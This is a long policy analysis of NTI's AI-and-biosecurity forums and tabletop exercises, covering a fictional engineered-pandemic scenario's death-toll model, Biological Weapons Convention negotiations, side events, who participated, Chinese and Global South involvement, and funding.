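The six regions have about 658,000 ventilators, and each patient uses one for 28 days, so the world can take about 23,500 new ventilator patients a day. Since 9 per cent of infected people seek a ventilator, supply runs out above about 260,000 new infections a day. By August 2027 the scenario reaches a cumulative total of roughly 86 million severe cases, while all the world's ventilators, in constant use, could treat 8.6 million people a year. Ventilators are also unevenly spread, with 21.5 per 100,000 people in the Americas and 3.1 in Africa.

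That is the main reason why deaths per recorded case reach 7.0 per cent. A second reason is that deaths lag behind infections. The model counts people as cases from the day they catch the virus, but those who become severely ill do so about two weeks later on average, and a patient on a ventilator may die later still. While an outbreak is growing fast, many cases are too recent to have ended in death, so deaths per case rise as growth slows.

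The August 2026 death toll is harder to explain. With 363,333 cases and a ventilator for everyone who sought one, at most about 5,300 people would have died, yet the story has 9,715 deaths. The extra deaths presumably happened in places without ventilators, which fits the severe shortages the story describes in poorer countries. But the published tables count ventilators only by region, and even the African region has about 36,000, roughly the number of severe cases worldwide at that point, so a reader cannot reproduce the August figure from them.

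The model has no input for AI capability. In the story, AI is part of the explanation for how the virus came to exist, but a virus with the same properties would kill as many people if it had come from an animal. The stories in NTI's 2021 and 2022 exercises had higher death tolls and no AI. The toll is also very sensitive to the assumptions about the response. If masks and distancing had cut transmission by two-thirds, the reproduction number would have fallen to 0.8 and the outbreak would have shrunk. The toll also depends on the end date, because people are still dying when the story stops, and vaccinating everyone at the assumed rate of 4 million doses a day would take more than five years.

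### What participants found, and what NTI recommended

The exercise does not estimate how likely such an attack is, because it starts after the attackers have found the scientists, made the virus work and escaped notice. The participants had no way to test how often a real group would manage all of this. The exercise also did not compare a group that had AI with one that did not, as a study of uplift would. The participants seem to have understood these limits, since several called the scenario a classic example of an event that security professionals worry about but assume is improbable.

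People outside the room can easily miss that an exercise's scenario is fictional. NTI's 2021 exercise used a fictional strain of monkeypox and a start date in 2022, and when a real monkeypox outbreak began that year, rumours about the exercise spread on social media. NTI had to explain that the match was a coincidence. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Lessons from the exercise* similarly warns that the modelling inputs for one of the centre's own exercises were fictional.

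An exercise is better at showing where experienced people see gaps, what they would do first and where they disagree. Severance and colleagues report six findings from the discussion:

1. The scenario is plausible and serious enough to justify action soon.
2. AI is making biological weapons easier to develop and is also increasing the worst harm they could do.
3. Existing security arrangements cannot deal with the threat, but there are many points at which someone could intervene.
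4. The developers of biological AI models can take the lead on good practice and technical safeguards.
5. The world needs an official international forum to assess and address these risks.
6. Safeguards should not place undue limits on useful science.

None of the 14 participants wanted to wait and see, but all had accepted an invitation to discuss the danger, so their disagreements are more informative. They broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could make such a virus at present. Some thought that LLMs and automated laboratories would soon enable less skilled people to do so. Others replied that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and hands-on laboratory skill.

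Participants also disagreed about how governments would use AI. One argued that governments usually have the experts they need for a weapons programme and so have less reason to use AI. Another suggested that AI might help terrorists mostly with attack and governments mostly with defence, for example through faster vaccine development and better disease surveillance. If so, AI would both increase the number of possible attackers and strengthen defences against them. The exercise could not show which effect is larger.

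Participants wanted narrow measures at critical steps and warned that hasty ones could create a false sense of security. They wanted to look beyond DNA orders to other supplies, financial transactions and communications that might reveal an attacker. One compared the problem to cryptocurrency, where regulators have learned to track digital assets and spot suspicious transfers. Participants, two of whom worked for the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, also cited the DNA synthesis industry as a model of self-regulation.

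The report ends with four recommendations. These are the authors' own, and Severance and colleagues state that they do not necessarily reflect the participants' views. NTI had followed the same practice in 2020 and 2022. The authors recommend that:

- governments, industry and philanthropic organisations fund research on guardrails for biological uses of AI;
- national governments set up institutes for AI safety and security, with biological risk as part of their mission;
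- international partners use a global platform to develop and spread good practice;
- scientists and security agencies use AI for defence, including disease surveillance, vaccine development and the detection of weapons programmes.

The recommendations only partly follow from the discussion. None of the six findings mentions national institutes, though several governments had already committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to creating them. The finding about an international forum also changed in the recommendations. Participants saw a need for an "official" forum, although they did not want a new formal regime. The report instead recommends a "global platform" and gives NTI's own AIxBio Global Forum as an example that deserves more international support. NTI's forum may well be useful, but it is not official, and the report is weak evidence that the participants had it in mind.

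### Other exercises and simulations since 2023

Some other events resemble these exercises but do not involve an AI-enabled attack scenario. The Trieste meeting of February 2024 simulated an institution rather than a crisis. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *BWC Scientific Advisory Body Proof of Concept* (2024), participants informally endorsed the meeting's report, which made no recommendations. NTI's exercise reports, by contrast, make recommendations that participants have not endorsed. At Munich in 2025, CEPI, NTI, Brown University's Pandemic Center and Foreign Policy also brought together senior health leaders and younger specialists from the Global South to discuss the misuse of AI. CEPI's *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness* describes this as a meeting and mentions no scenario.

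The most recent exercise dealt with what happens after an outbreak begins. CEPI, RAND and the Pandemic Center held it at the Global Health Security Conference in Malaysia in June 2026, under the title The 100 Days Mission Under Pressure. The 100 Days Mission is a goal, embraced by the G7 and G20, to have vaccines and other medical countermeasures ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. *New models of health-defence collaboration* (Hebbeler, Cameron and Zakaria, 2026) describes the scenario, in which a new pathogen of unknown origin appears on a docked naval vessel and at a music festival in the same port city. Senior defence and health leaders from four continents had to decide which capabilities to build together before such a crisis.

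The organisers' account does not mention AI in the scenario, and it mentions engineered pathogens only as one of the threats that faster vaccines would help to counter. This follows from the exercise's focus on vaccines. Someone trying to prevent an attack needs to know which tools the attacker used, but a vaccine manufacturer has much the same work to do whether the virus came from an animal, an accident or a terrorist. Participants from both sectors gave top priority to sustained investment in medical countermeasures research. They also wanted secure laboratories, logistics agreements between civilian and military systems before a crisis, and vaccines that poorer countries could use easily, for example ones that require a single dose and less refrigeration.

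The two exercises complement each other. In NTI's 2025 scenario, the vaccine arrives on day 400, after the virus has spread through every region. The Malaysian exercise examined how to cut that time to 100 days, which would help against an AI-designed virus even if every safeguard on AI models had failed. The organisers are also somewhat connected. Elizabeth Cameron of the Pandemic Center was the first author of NTI's 2020 report, took part in the 2025 exercise, and advised on the exercise with FP Analytics (Brown Pandemic Center, 2024).

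In August 2026 the three organisations published a full report, CEPI's *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), which is separate from the strategy RAND published the same month. The report identifies the parts of the mission where closer cooperation between health and defence would make the most difference. Hebbeler and colleagues had already said they wanted governments and alliances such as NATO to use its recommendations.

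## How do side events link AI summits to the Biological Weapons Convention?

A side event is a meeting held alongside an official summit or treaty session but not part of its formal proceedings. In Geneva, where the BWC's members meet, side events often take place during the lunch break. The US government hosted one on 15 December 2025, from 13:15 to 14:45, with a speech followed by a panel (UNODA flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats*, 2025). Nonprofit organisations also hold side events, both in Geneva and at the AI summits, the series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

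### What standing do the conclusions have?

A side event's conclusions have no standing in the BWC's formal record unless a state takes them up. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) records that negotiators drew on working papers, statements and presentations from member states, and technical briefings from intergovernmental organisations. It lists nongovernmental organisations only as attendees, under a separate rule of procedure. To get an idea into the text, a nonprofit has to persuade a delegation to submit a working paper or propose the wording.

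Even when nongovernmental organisations have a slot in the official timetable, they speak outside the formal debate. The programme of the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025), the convention's annual meeting, placed their statements in an "informal session" on 16 December. The draft report would give them a slightly larger role in one area, a proposed fund for international cooperation. A foundation, company or nonprofit that contributed at least 20 per cent of the fund's target budget could observe the steering group and speak there. The threshold for a state without a seat is 10 per cent.

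### The AI summits

NTI launched its 2023 report in London on the margins of the Bletchley Park summit. In NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, Jaime Yassif, who co-wrote the report, welcomed the biosecurity elements in the summit's agenda and in President Biden's order on AI, issued the same day as the report. The agenda already included biosecurity when the report was published, so the published report can't have put it there, although earlier conversations with officials might have helped. In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments expressed particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

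The ministerial statement from the Seoul summit of May 2024 recognised that an AI model could pose a severe risk if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. This is close to the BWC's subject, but the statement is not binding, so it created no duty for the negotiators in Geneva.

IBBIS, the DNA-screening organisation that NTI incubated, held a session with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security at the Paris summit in February 2025. The summit's official statement focused on access to AI, sustainability and work. The fourth summit took place in India in February 2026, the same month as a BWC negotiating session in Geneva and an NTI roundtable in Munich. Some BWC delegations usually have only one person available, so a small country would struggle to follow all three events.

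Nonprofits face opposite problems at AI summits and at Biological Weapons Convention meetings in Geneva. Each summit has a new host with its own priorities, so biology can be prominent one year and marginal the next. The Geneva meetings are always about biological weapons, but changing any text there is extremely difficult.

### The Trieste exercise

The most direct link between AI summits and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is the InterAcademy Partnership's trial of a science advisory body for the convention, held in Trieste on 27–28 February 2024. The convention's members had decided in 2022 to develop such a body but had not settled its design. In the "hybrid" design under discussion, experts from all member states would gather information on a topic, and a smaller group would then study it further.

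The Partnership simulated both stages, the first online in November 2023 and the second at a meeting in Trieste, to which it invited 20 online observers and 38 participants from 32 countries. InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* records the Trieste meeting, which began with three briefings. In one, Nicole Wheeler, an author of NTI's 2023 report, presented that report's results. Participants then split into two groups, and each discussed how AI could help or harm security and international cooperation.

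Participants thought that AI-enabled protein design was immediately relevant to the BWC, because someone could use it to design toxins. They also noted that a digital design is not yet a weapon. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some of the discussion was about the risk that speculation about AI would distract governments from older and more probable threats.

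They also saw possible benefits for the convention. AI could help screen DNA orders, trace an attack to its source, and summarise the annual reports that states exchange, if states agreed to share them in a common digital space.

AI might narrow the gap between richer and poorer countries by making information easier to share, or it might widen the gap because poorer countries can't afford to use it well. According to the record, these views appear to contradict each other because the more hopeful discussion left out the cost of adopting and maintaining the tools.

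The participants made no formal recommendations, but they wanted a continuous review of AI, possibly as a standing item on the advisory body's agenda. They also suggested a primer on AI for the convention's members and a temporary working group of specialists in virology, biochemistry and AI.

The organisers judged their trial a success. It showed that scientists from many countries could agree on an account of a complicated subject in two days, but it left out much of what makes the real negotiations hard. The participants only had to accept the report as an accurate record of their discussion, and no government would have to pay for anything or change its policy as a result.

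### Consensus in Geneva

The BWC working group decides by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. According to an article reproduced on Longterm Wiki, one state undermined a year's progress on the final evening of the December 2024 session.

The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, then tried to focus the talks on written text. He circulated a paper of possible elements in May 2025 and a fuller "rolling text" for the sixth session that August. He described the rolling text as a tool and not an outcome in itself, according to CBW Events (2025). NTI held two side events at the August session.

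After its December 2025 session failed, the group added another in February 2026. At that session, the Russian delegation suggested that delegates were only on a "first reading" of the text, but the chair firmly rejected this (CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026)). CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) records modest progress by the end of that week, but the group again adopted only a procedural report.

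By then the draft was colour-coded. Green text is wording that delegations have agreed in a formal session, and yellow text is wording they have agreed informally. Even the green text is provisional, because no state has to stand by it if the whole document fails.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that Meyer opened the August 2026 session by pointing to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between these capabilities and governments' ability to understand and govern them, and told delegates that "closing that gap is precisely why our work here matters". He then began to turn yellow text green. A delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and objections to several others followed. Meyer asked why delegates had accepted wording in informal consultations that they would not accept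 in the plenary.

Progress improved later in the week, and by the end the convention's secretariat calculated that 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. This figure probably overstates how close the group is to agreement, because the most contentious issues remain: the role of consensus in any new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting, and trade sanctions. The chair had set all three aside, though delegations made some progress on sanctions during the session.

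CBW Events identifies Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, but other delegations were also obstacles in August. The United States opposed letting donors other than member states contribute to the cooperation fund, and it alone declined to join a consensus on geographical and gender balance in selecting scientific experts. India, China and the Netherlands also defended particular wording.

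### The US proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

The announcement gave almost no detail. NTI welcomed it, saying that it had long supported using advanced technology to strengthen the convention, and pointed to its recent report on transparency in bioscience. Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the BWC's members should stop analysing the proposal's details and take advantage of the unexpected political opening. *A very thin gruel indeed*, published by The Trench, was sceptical and said that a serious initiative could be expected to produce concept notes, a working paper or an explanation from an official.

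SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, examined how AI and distributed ledgers (shared digital records that are hard to alter) could support the ban on biological weapons (SIPRI 2026). It also raised questions about data integrity, human oversight, and how to balance transparency with security.

The larger difficulty is that AI can't replace an agreement between states. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that members need a standing verification regime to settle how they collect, provide, analyse and follow up on information. AI could help with the analysis, but it could not require a government to hand over its records or admit an inspector.

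Follow-up matters because the same equipment and research can serve medicine or weapons. The Trieste participants had already concluded that an AI system could spot suspicious patterns but probably could not determine intent. If, for example, a system examined 10,000 laboratories, one of which was making weapons, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms. Somebody would have to investigate each one to find the real case, and the BWC has no inspectors to do this.

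The United States presented the proposal in Geneva at its lunchtime side event in December. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control and international security, gave the keynote speech, accompanied by officials from other departments. The questions on the flyer were introductory, starting with "What exactly is AI?" CBW Events (2025) reported that many aspects remained unresolved but thought that DiNanno's attendance showed the political attention the proposal was getting.

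The US proposal for an AI verification system had made little visible progress by August 2026. When the ninth session opened, the only working paper was one from Iran about attacks on medical and biological facilities. CBW Events' daily reports on the session cover the arguments over verification at some length but do not mention the US proposal. They do record that the US delegation raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. A voluntary AI system would not need those words, but it would also be harder to describe as enforcement.

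### The Munich roundtable

In February 2026, NTI held a roundtable on modernising the BWC at the Munich Security Conference. Unlike NTI's earlier exercises there, it was a discussion without a fictional crisis. According to NTI (2026), participants said that consensus decision-making and limited institutional support constrain reform. They discussed how to build on recent political momentum, including the proposals for AI verification. They also wanted the convention to have more private industry involvement and stronger transparency measures.

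The AI verification idea therefore came to the roundtable partly from a government, although NTI had supported similar technology before. Nonprofits usually hope for the reverse, with officials adopting a forum's recommendations. Participants also worked on a strategic vision for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. In its account, NTI does not say what the vision contains or which governments support it.

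### Has any BWC text changed?

Some of the same people and ideas appear in both settings. Wheeler is the clearest example. She helped write the report that NTI launched alongside the Bletchley summit, and she presented it in Trieste four months later. NTI has also worked in both settings. Synthesis screening, a central recommendation of the 2023 report, was also on the Trieste list of possible benefits from AI.

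The convention's text has not changed, however, and the working group has adopted only procedural reports. The October 2025 draft did not mention AI in its sections on science or verification. It encouraged states to watch "emerging and converging technologies" and to voluntarily use horizon scanning. This phrase covers AI, and diplomats may prefer it because it will also cover future technologies, but it does not specify what AI developers and DNA manufacturers should do.

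The draft connects most closely with the Trieste exercise in its design of the science mechanism. In August 2026 delegations agreed the wording of a paragraph allowing temporary working groups, the kind of body the Trieste participants had wanted for AI. They also settled the reporting schedule, under which a Review Group would report to states every year and the review conference would receive a five-year compilation. A separate Reporting Committee would have a limited membership, so the mechanism appears to follow the hybrid design.

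This is weak evidence of influence because the hybrid design was under discussion before the Trieste meeting, and the Partnership set out to test it. Temporary working groups also exist under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The exercise may have reassured some delegations that the design could work, but the published record can't establish that.

The draft also proposes a new working group on compliance and verification, which could still bring AI verification into the process. The group's tasks would include studying scientific developments that might make new measures possible. If states agree to create it, it would normally report to the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. Meyer has said some decisions may need to take effect at the 2027 conference to avoid such a wait.

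### Why hold informal meetings anyway?

Informal agreement does not guarantee formal agreement, as the yellow paragraphs showed in August 2026, even though they came from consultations among the negotiators themselves. A side event is an even weaker guide to what states will accept, because many of the speakers represent no government.

Informal meetings can go ahead when the formal process can't. Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting in December 2025, and states met for only one day. The US side event took place that day, but the informal session for nongovernmental organisations was scheduled for the next day and presumably never happened.

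They can also include people whose governments disagree. One of the two rapporteurs in Trieste came from the Pasteur Institute of Iran, and the science adviser came from a US national laboratory.

CBW Events observed that in August 2026 legal drafting had replaced the earlier discussions of what science advice is for, and suggested reminding delegates of these concepts before December. A good side event can do this in a lunch break, but it takes time from delegations already struggling to cover several groups meeting in parallel.

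The annual meeting that follows the working group's last session in December will set the dates of the review conference. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to ask whether another forum would be better. CBW Events considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, the obvious alternative. It would offer a place to discuss science advice and investigations of alleged attacks without the BWC's long-running dispute over technology transfers.

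## Who takes part, and who is missing?

Three published lists give the best picture of who takes part in NTI's work. NTI names 19 of the AIxBio Global Forum's more than 25 members. Severance and colleagues name the two co-chairs and all 14 participants in the February 2025 Munich exercise. NTI's web version of the July 2025 statement lists 43 signatories.

The three lists have 76 entries but 60 different people. Only James Diggans of Twist Bioscience and Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, appear on all three.

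In the tables, each person counts under the country where their listed institution has its headquarters, regardless of nationality. For example, Jane Halton is Australian but counts under Europe because she chairs CEPI, which is headquartered in Oslo. "Unclear" covers people with no listed institution and those whose institution has no obvious single country, such as Helen Clark of The Elders. The tables leave out the Munich co-chairs.

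| Country of institution | Forum members named | Munich exercise, 2025 | July 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rest of Europe | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| India | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Nigeria | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Argentina | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Singapore and South Korea | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Unclear | 3 | 1 | 4 |
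| Total | 19 | 14 | 43 |

In the second table, "government" includes public research agencies, and "university" includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state body. "Other" covers consultancies, a former official, people with no listed employer and a few organisations that are hard to classify.

| Sector | Forum members named | Munich exercise, 2025 | July 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
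| Government | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI company | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| DNA synthesis company | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| University or research academy | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Nonprofit or think tank | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| Funder | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 19 | 14 | 43 |

Where the country is clear, US institutions account for 3 of 16 forum members, 8 of 13 exercise participants and 20 of 39 signatories. The forum's public membership is therefore much more international than the exercise was.

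Few participants come from industry. Conor Griffin of Google DeepMind and Anjali Gopal of Anthropic are the only people on any participant list who work for a developer of large AI models. Nobody is listed from OpenAI, Meta or a Chinese developer. The 14 Munich participants concluded that developers of biological AI models should take the lead on safeguards, but none of them was listed as working for an AI developer.

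Twist is the only DNA manufacturer on the lists. No Chinese manufacturer appears, although China's DNA synthesis market was worth 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about an eighth of the worldwide total of 7.16 billion (Zhang, 2025, *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*).

Only three people were listed at government bodies: Nicole Wheeler at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Judith Chukwuebinim Okolo at Nigeria's biotechnology agency, and Roman Woelfel at the German armed forces' microbiology institute. All three bodies do or fund research, and none is a ministry that would draft a law on AI or DNA synthesis.

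### What the unnamed members could change

The published list has 19 names, so if the forum has more than 25 members, at least seven are unnamed. If it has exactly 26 and all seven unnamed members work at US institutions, the American share rises from 3 of 19 to at least 10 of 26, or 38 per cent. If none do, it could be as low as 3 of 26, or 12 per cent. The number of AI company employees could likewise rise from one to eight. The published list therefore can't show whether Americans or companies dominate the forum.

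NTI lists only members who "wished to highlight their participation". Serving officials and company employees may need permission to be named, so the list may well underrepresent both groups.

Other meetings support this suspicion. NTI reports that the first session, in April 2024, included people from multilateral institutions and from Anthropic, which has nobody among the 19 named members. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, NTI and RAND held a side event that included policymakers and experts from AI safety institutes. But NTI often describes participants only by type. It did so for the more than 50 experts at its two working-group sessions in autumn 2024, so outsiders cannot count how many came from each country or company.

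### The Chinese participants

The forum's two named members from Chinese institutions are Weiwen Zhang of Tianjin University and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Xiao Qian, from a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, joined Tse at the Munich exercise. Their institutions have different relationships with the Chinese government.

Tianjin University founded its Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy in September 2016. Two months later, the centre's experts attended a BWC review conference with China's foreign ministry, according to China Daily's *TJU's commitment to Biosafety* (2018). At the conference, the head of the Chinese delegation said that government departments had established long-term cooperation with the centre. Tianjin University describes the centre as the first Chinese nongovernmental organisation recognised by the BWC, but also says that the foreign and science ministries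 supported its work on a code of conduct for biologists.

China and Pakistan submitted that code to the BWC in 2016. Tianjin's centre then worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership to revise it into the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, ten principles for preventing the misuse of biological research. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, the three organisations worked in close contact with the US State Department and China's foreign ministry. In November 2022 the Chinese ministry sponsored a side event in Geneva, co-organised by Tianjin University, to seek the BWC's endorsement of the guidelines. With official support, the centre did not have to look for a delegation willing to submit its ideas, as most nonprofits do. Its closeness to the ministry also makes it harder to tell when the centre is expressing an independent view.

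Concordia AI has bases in China and Singapore. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, it used the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to release a report on the state of AI safety in China and launch a new version of a platform for monitoring the risks of advanced models. The conference is China's biggest AI gathering, and President Xi attended that year. Concordia also held its own safety forum there. Its role at the conference suggests that the authorities accept its work but does not show that they direct it.

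Xiao Qian is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, was its founding chair. Tsinghua is a founding member of the association that acts as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist who signed NTI's July 2025 statement, gave a keynote about the growth of AI safety work in China. These people can pass ideas to officials fairly directly, though there is no public record of what they passed on after Munich.

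### What Chinese institutions have endorsed

Two documents show what Chinese institutions are willing to support on AI and biology. The first is INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025). INHR, a US-registered organisation with an arm in Geneva, runs a dialogue on military AI with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its participants are retired generals, diplomats and specialists from 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. The dialogue set up a working group on AI and biology in May 2024.

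The group's 20 recommendations have 14 endorsers, including INHR. Four are based in China: Tianjin's centre, Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They endorsed proposals that governments test powerful models for dangerous biological capabilities, set up screening policies for DNA manufacturers and makers of benchtop synthesisers, and consider limiting the release of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. These endorsements are stronger evidence of institutional support than NTI's July 2025 statement, which people signed as individuals.

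The second document is a joint statement that NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) issued in February 2026 (NTI 2026). It came from a "Track II" dialogue, meaning talks between experts who do not represent their governments. The two organisations held one such dialogue online in April 2024, according to NTI, and another in Beijing in November 2025. One of the statement's seven points, absent from the July 2025 statement, called for mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, in line with each country's own laws.

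NTI and CACDA probably reached this agreement partly by limiting the subject of their joint statement. They call for cooperation against misuse by non-state actors, which both governments have reason to oppose, but do not discuss how either country could reassure the other about a state weapons programme. They also say that nobody should ever create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules found in living things.

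### What limits wider contact with China?

Political distrust is the most obvious obstacle. Wang reported in *China proposes global code of conduct on biosecurity* that China presented the Tianjin guidelines in Geneva during a dispute with the United States over whether the coronavirus had escaped from a laboratory. NTI says that strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security and that NTI is trying to keep the experts talking. Contact on biology would need support from the same two governments.

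China made biosecurity a core part of national security in 2014, and its 2020 Biosecurity Law built on this approach, according to the Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026). The policy covers genetic and biological resources as well as disease outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so Chinese scientists who want to share biological datasets abroad may also have to consider whether doing so raises a national security issue.

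The new NTI–Concordia AI working group was designed with such limits in mind. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), members may discuss only lawfully public information, and only at a high level. They may not exchange exact prompts, private test questions, model weights or ways around safeguards. These rules reduce the legal and security risks, but they prevent Chinese and American evaluators from running the same confidential test and comparing results.

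The contacts described here also leave out the developers of some of the most important models. Goldsmith, who works on AI governance at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that China and the United States are neglecting the biological risk from openly released models. Concordia's Chinese contacts could help with this, but the lists name nobody from the Chinese companies that release such models.

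Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* notes that the biological section of one Chinese white paper does not mention risks from AI, but that other government bodies have discussed biological risks from AI.

### What did participants from the Global South ask for?

Two of the forum's named members work at Nigerian institutions. Oyewale Tomori is at a centre for the genomics of infectious diseases at Redeemer's University, and Ayodotun Bobadoye is at the Global Emerging Pathogens Treatment Consortium. Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project may be a third, but NTI does not state where his organisation is based. The two members from India are Suryesh Namdeo of the Indian Institute of Science and Lieutenant General Ravi Panwar of the United Services Institution of India, a defence think tank. Lobna Ben Khelifa works at Applied Science University in Jordan, and Maria Espona works at ArgIQ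 in Argentina.

NTI's accounts do not attribute particular requests to any of these people. The clearest request at the first session was for countries without advanced AI to help design safeguards. In October 2025, an article in ThePrint, an Indian outlet, made the related argument that the Global South should help evaluate the risks, and that countries need their own ability to respond because a fast pandemic would spread before others could supply vaccines.

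Fair access matters because safeguards can exclude legitimate scientists. The Munich participants considered a version of managed access in which users of the riskiest tools would have to prove their institutional affiliation and scientific credentials and document their project. A well-known American university could do this easily, but a small laboratory in Lagos with an equally good reason to use the tool might find it much harder to satisfy a developer that had never heard of it.

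Several of the Munich participants wanted researchers from all regions to be able to use the tools, and warned that strict controls could widen the gap between countries in science and pandemic preparedness. In two of their four recommendations, Severance and colleagues asked for research on safeguards that preserve equitable access, and for a global platform that would balance access with security.

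Concern about fair access reached NTI's recommendations, but there is little evidence that members from the Global South put it there. None of the 14 Munich participants was listed at an institution in Africa, India, the Arab world or Latin America. The July 2025 statement has six signatories from Nigerian, Indian and Argentine institutions, but neither it nor the three actions NTI recommended alongside it include a request for fair access. The statement may have omitted one because it was a short warning about risk.

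Requests for laboratories or equipment have been less successful. None of the four Munich recommendations is for a government or funder to pay for them in poorer countries. INHR recommended investment in training, but not that richer countries fund laboratories elsewhere. The Indian defence think tank and a body based in Guinea and Switzerland endorsed INHR's recommendations. Without this funding, a scientist in a poorer country might be allowed to use a design tool but be unable to make or test what it designs.

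Other convenors have brought in scientists from these regions as speakers. In Trieste, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria gave one of the three opening briefings, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2024).

### Were sceptics in the room?

Some attendees doubted parts of the forums' case. In Munich, participants disagreed over practical barriers, and most wanted to reject controls on training data or explore them only in very limited contexts, because so much biological data is already public. Some dismissed codes of conduct as possible "security theater". The disagreements were about how the danger might develop and which remedies would work. Severance and colleagues did not name the people who raised these doubts.

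The best-known sceptics are absent from all three lists. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has long argued in her publications that the need for practical know-how and good organisation is a major barrier to making biological weapons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have written that they doubt the value of restricting AI models and prefer to strengthen defences elsewhere. All three may have declined an invitation or attended a meeting with no published list, so their absence does not show that NTI left them out.

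Not all the signatories are alarmists. Cassidy Nelson signed the July 2025 statement, and her institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has warned that people could either overstate or miss the threat from AI and biology. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, also took a measured view and found current biological AI models limited. A signature on a shared warning does not show how serious each signatory thinks the risk is, or how soon they expect it.

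People who accept invitations to these forums tend to favour safeguards. This matters little when the task is to design a screening method, but it becomes a problem when a convenor cites the participants' agreement as evidence that the risk is large.

### Why keep the groups small and closed?

NTI's working group with Concordia AI meets by invitation, does not publish its membership and follows the Chatham House rule. NTI says this lets evaluators discuss the weaknesses of published tests candidly. This is plausible, since an employee of an AI company might admit that a test is poor if the admission will not appear in the press, and a Chinese or American participant might face political criticism simply for attending.

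Organisations that test models for biological capabilities can ask to join the group, and NTI then arranges a call to see whether they fit. NTI also plans to publish the group's methods and reporting standards. People could email NTI to add their names to the July 2025 statement.

Secrecy, however, makes a group's recommendations harder for outsiders to assess. If a group recommends how to interpret a safety test, outsiders will want to know whether its members work for the company whose model is being tested. They can judge the published method on its merits, but they can't tell who was missing from the discussion or whose objections the group rejected. The Munich participants made a similar point about managed access, saying that scientists would trust a system more if they could see how it worked and help design it.

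A forum can sometimes name its participants while keeping their remarks confidential. Severance and colleagues named everyone at the Munich exercise without attributing comments to them. A working group could do the same, or at least publish how many members come from each country and sector. Publishing only these counts would still protect anyone who could not safely admit to taking part.

### Who paid?

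Only some convenors disclose who paid for a particular meeting. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded the 2025 Munich exercise, which Severance and colleagues say would not have been possible without its support. Rivers, Cicero and colleagues (2019) disclose in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in the Era of Synthetic Biology* that Open Philanthropy also sponsored an earlier meeting between Johns Hopkins and Tianjin's centre. Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs donate, supported the dialogue behind INHR's recommendations.

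NTI's page for the AIxBio Global Forum lists no funder. Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, belongs to the forum and signed its statement. Sentinel Bio also endorsed INHR's recommendations. Open Philanthropy supported NTI specifically to reduce global catastrophic biological risks, so meetings it pays for are more likely to start from the assumption that such risks deserve attention. None of this shows that a funder dictated a conclusion.

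## Does the evidence support the forums' account of the risk?

The forums made their main claims about the risk in 2023 and 2025, and most of the research that can test them came later.

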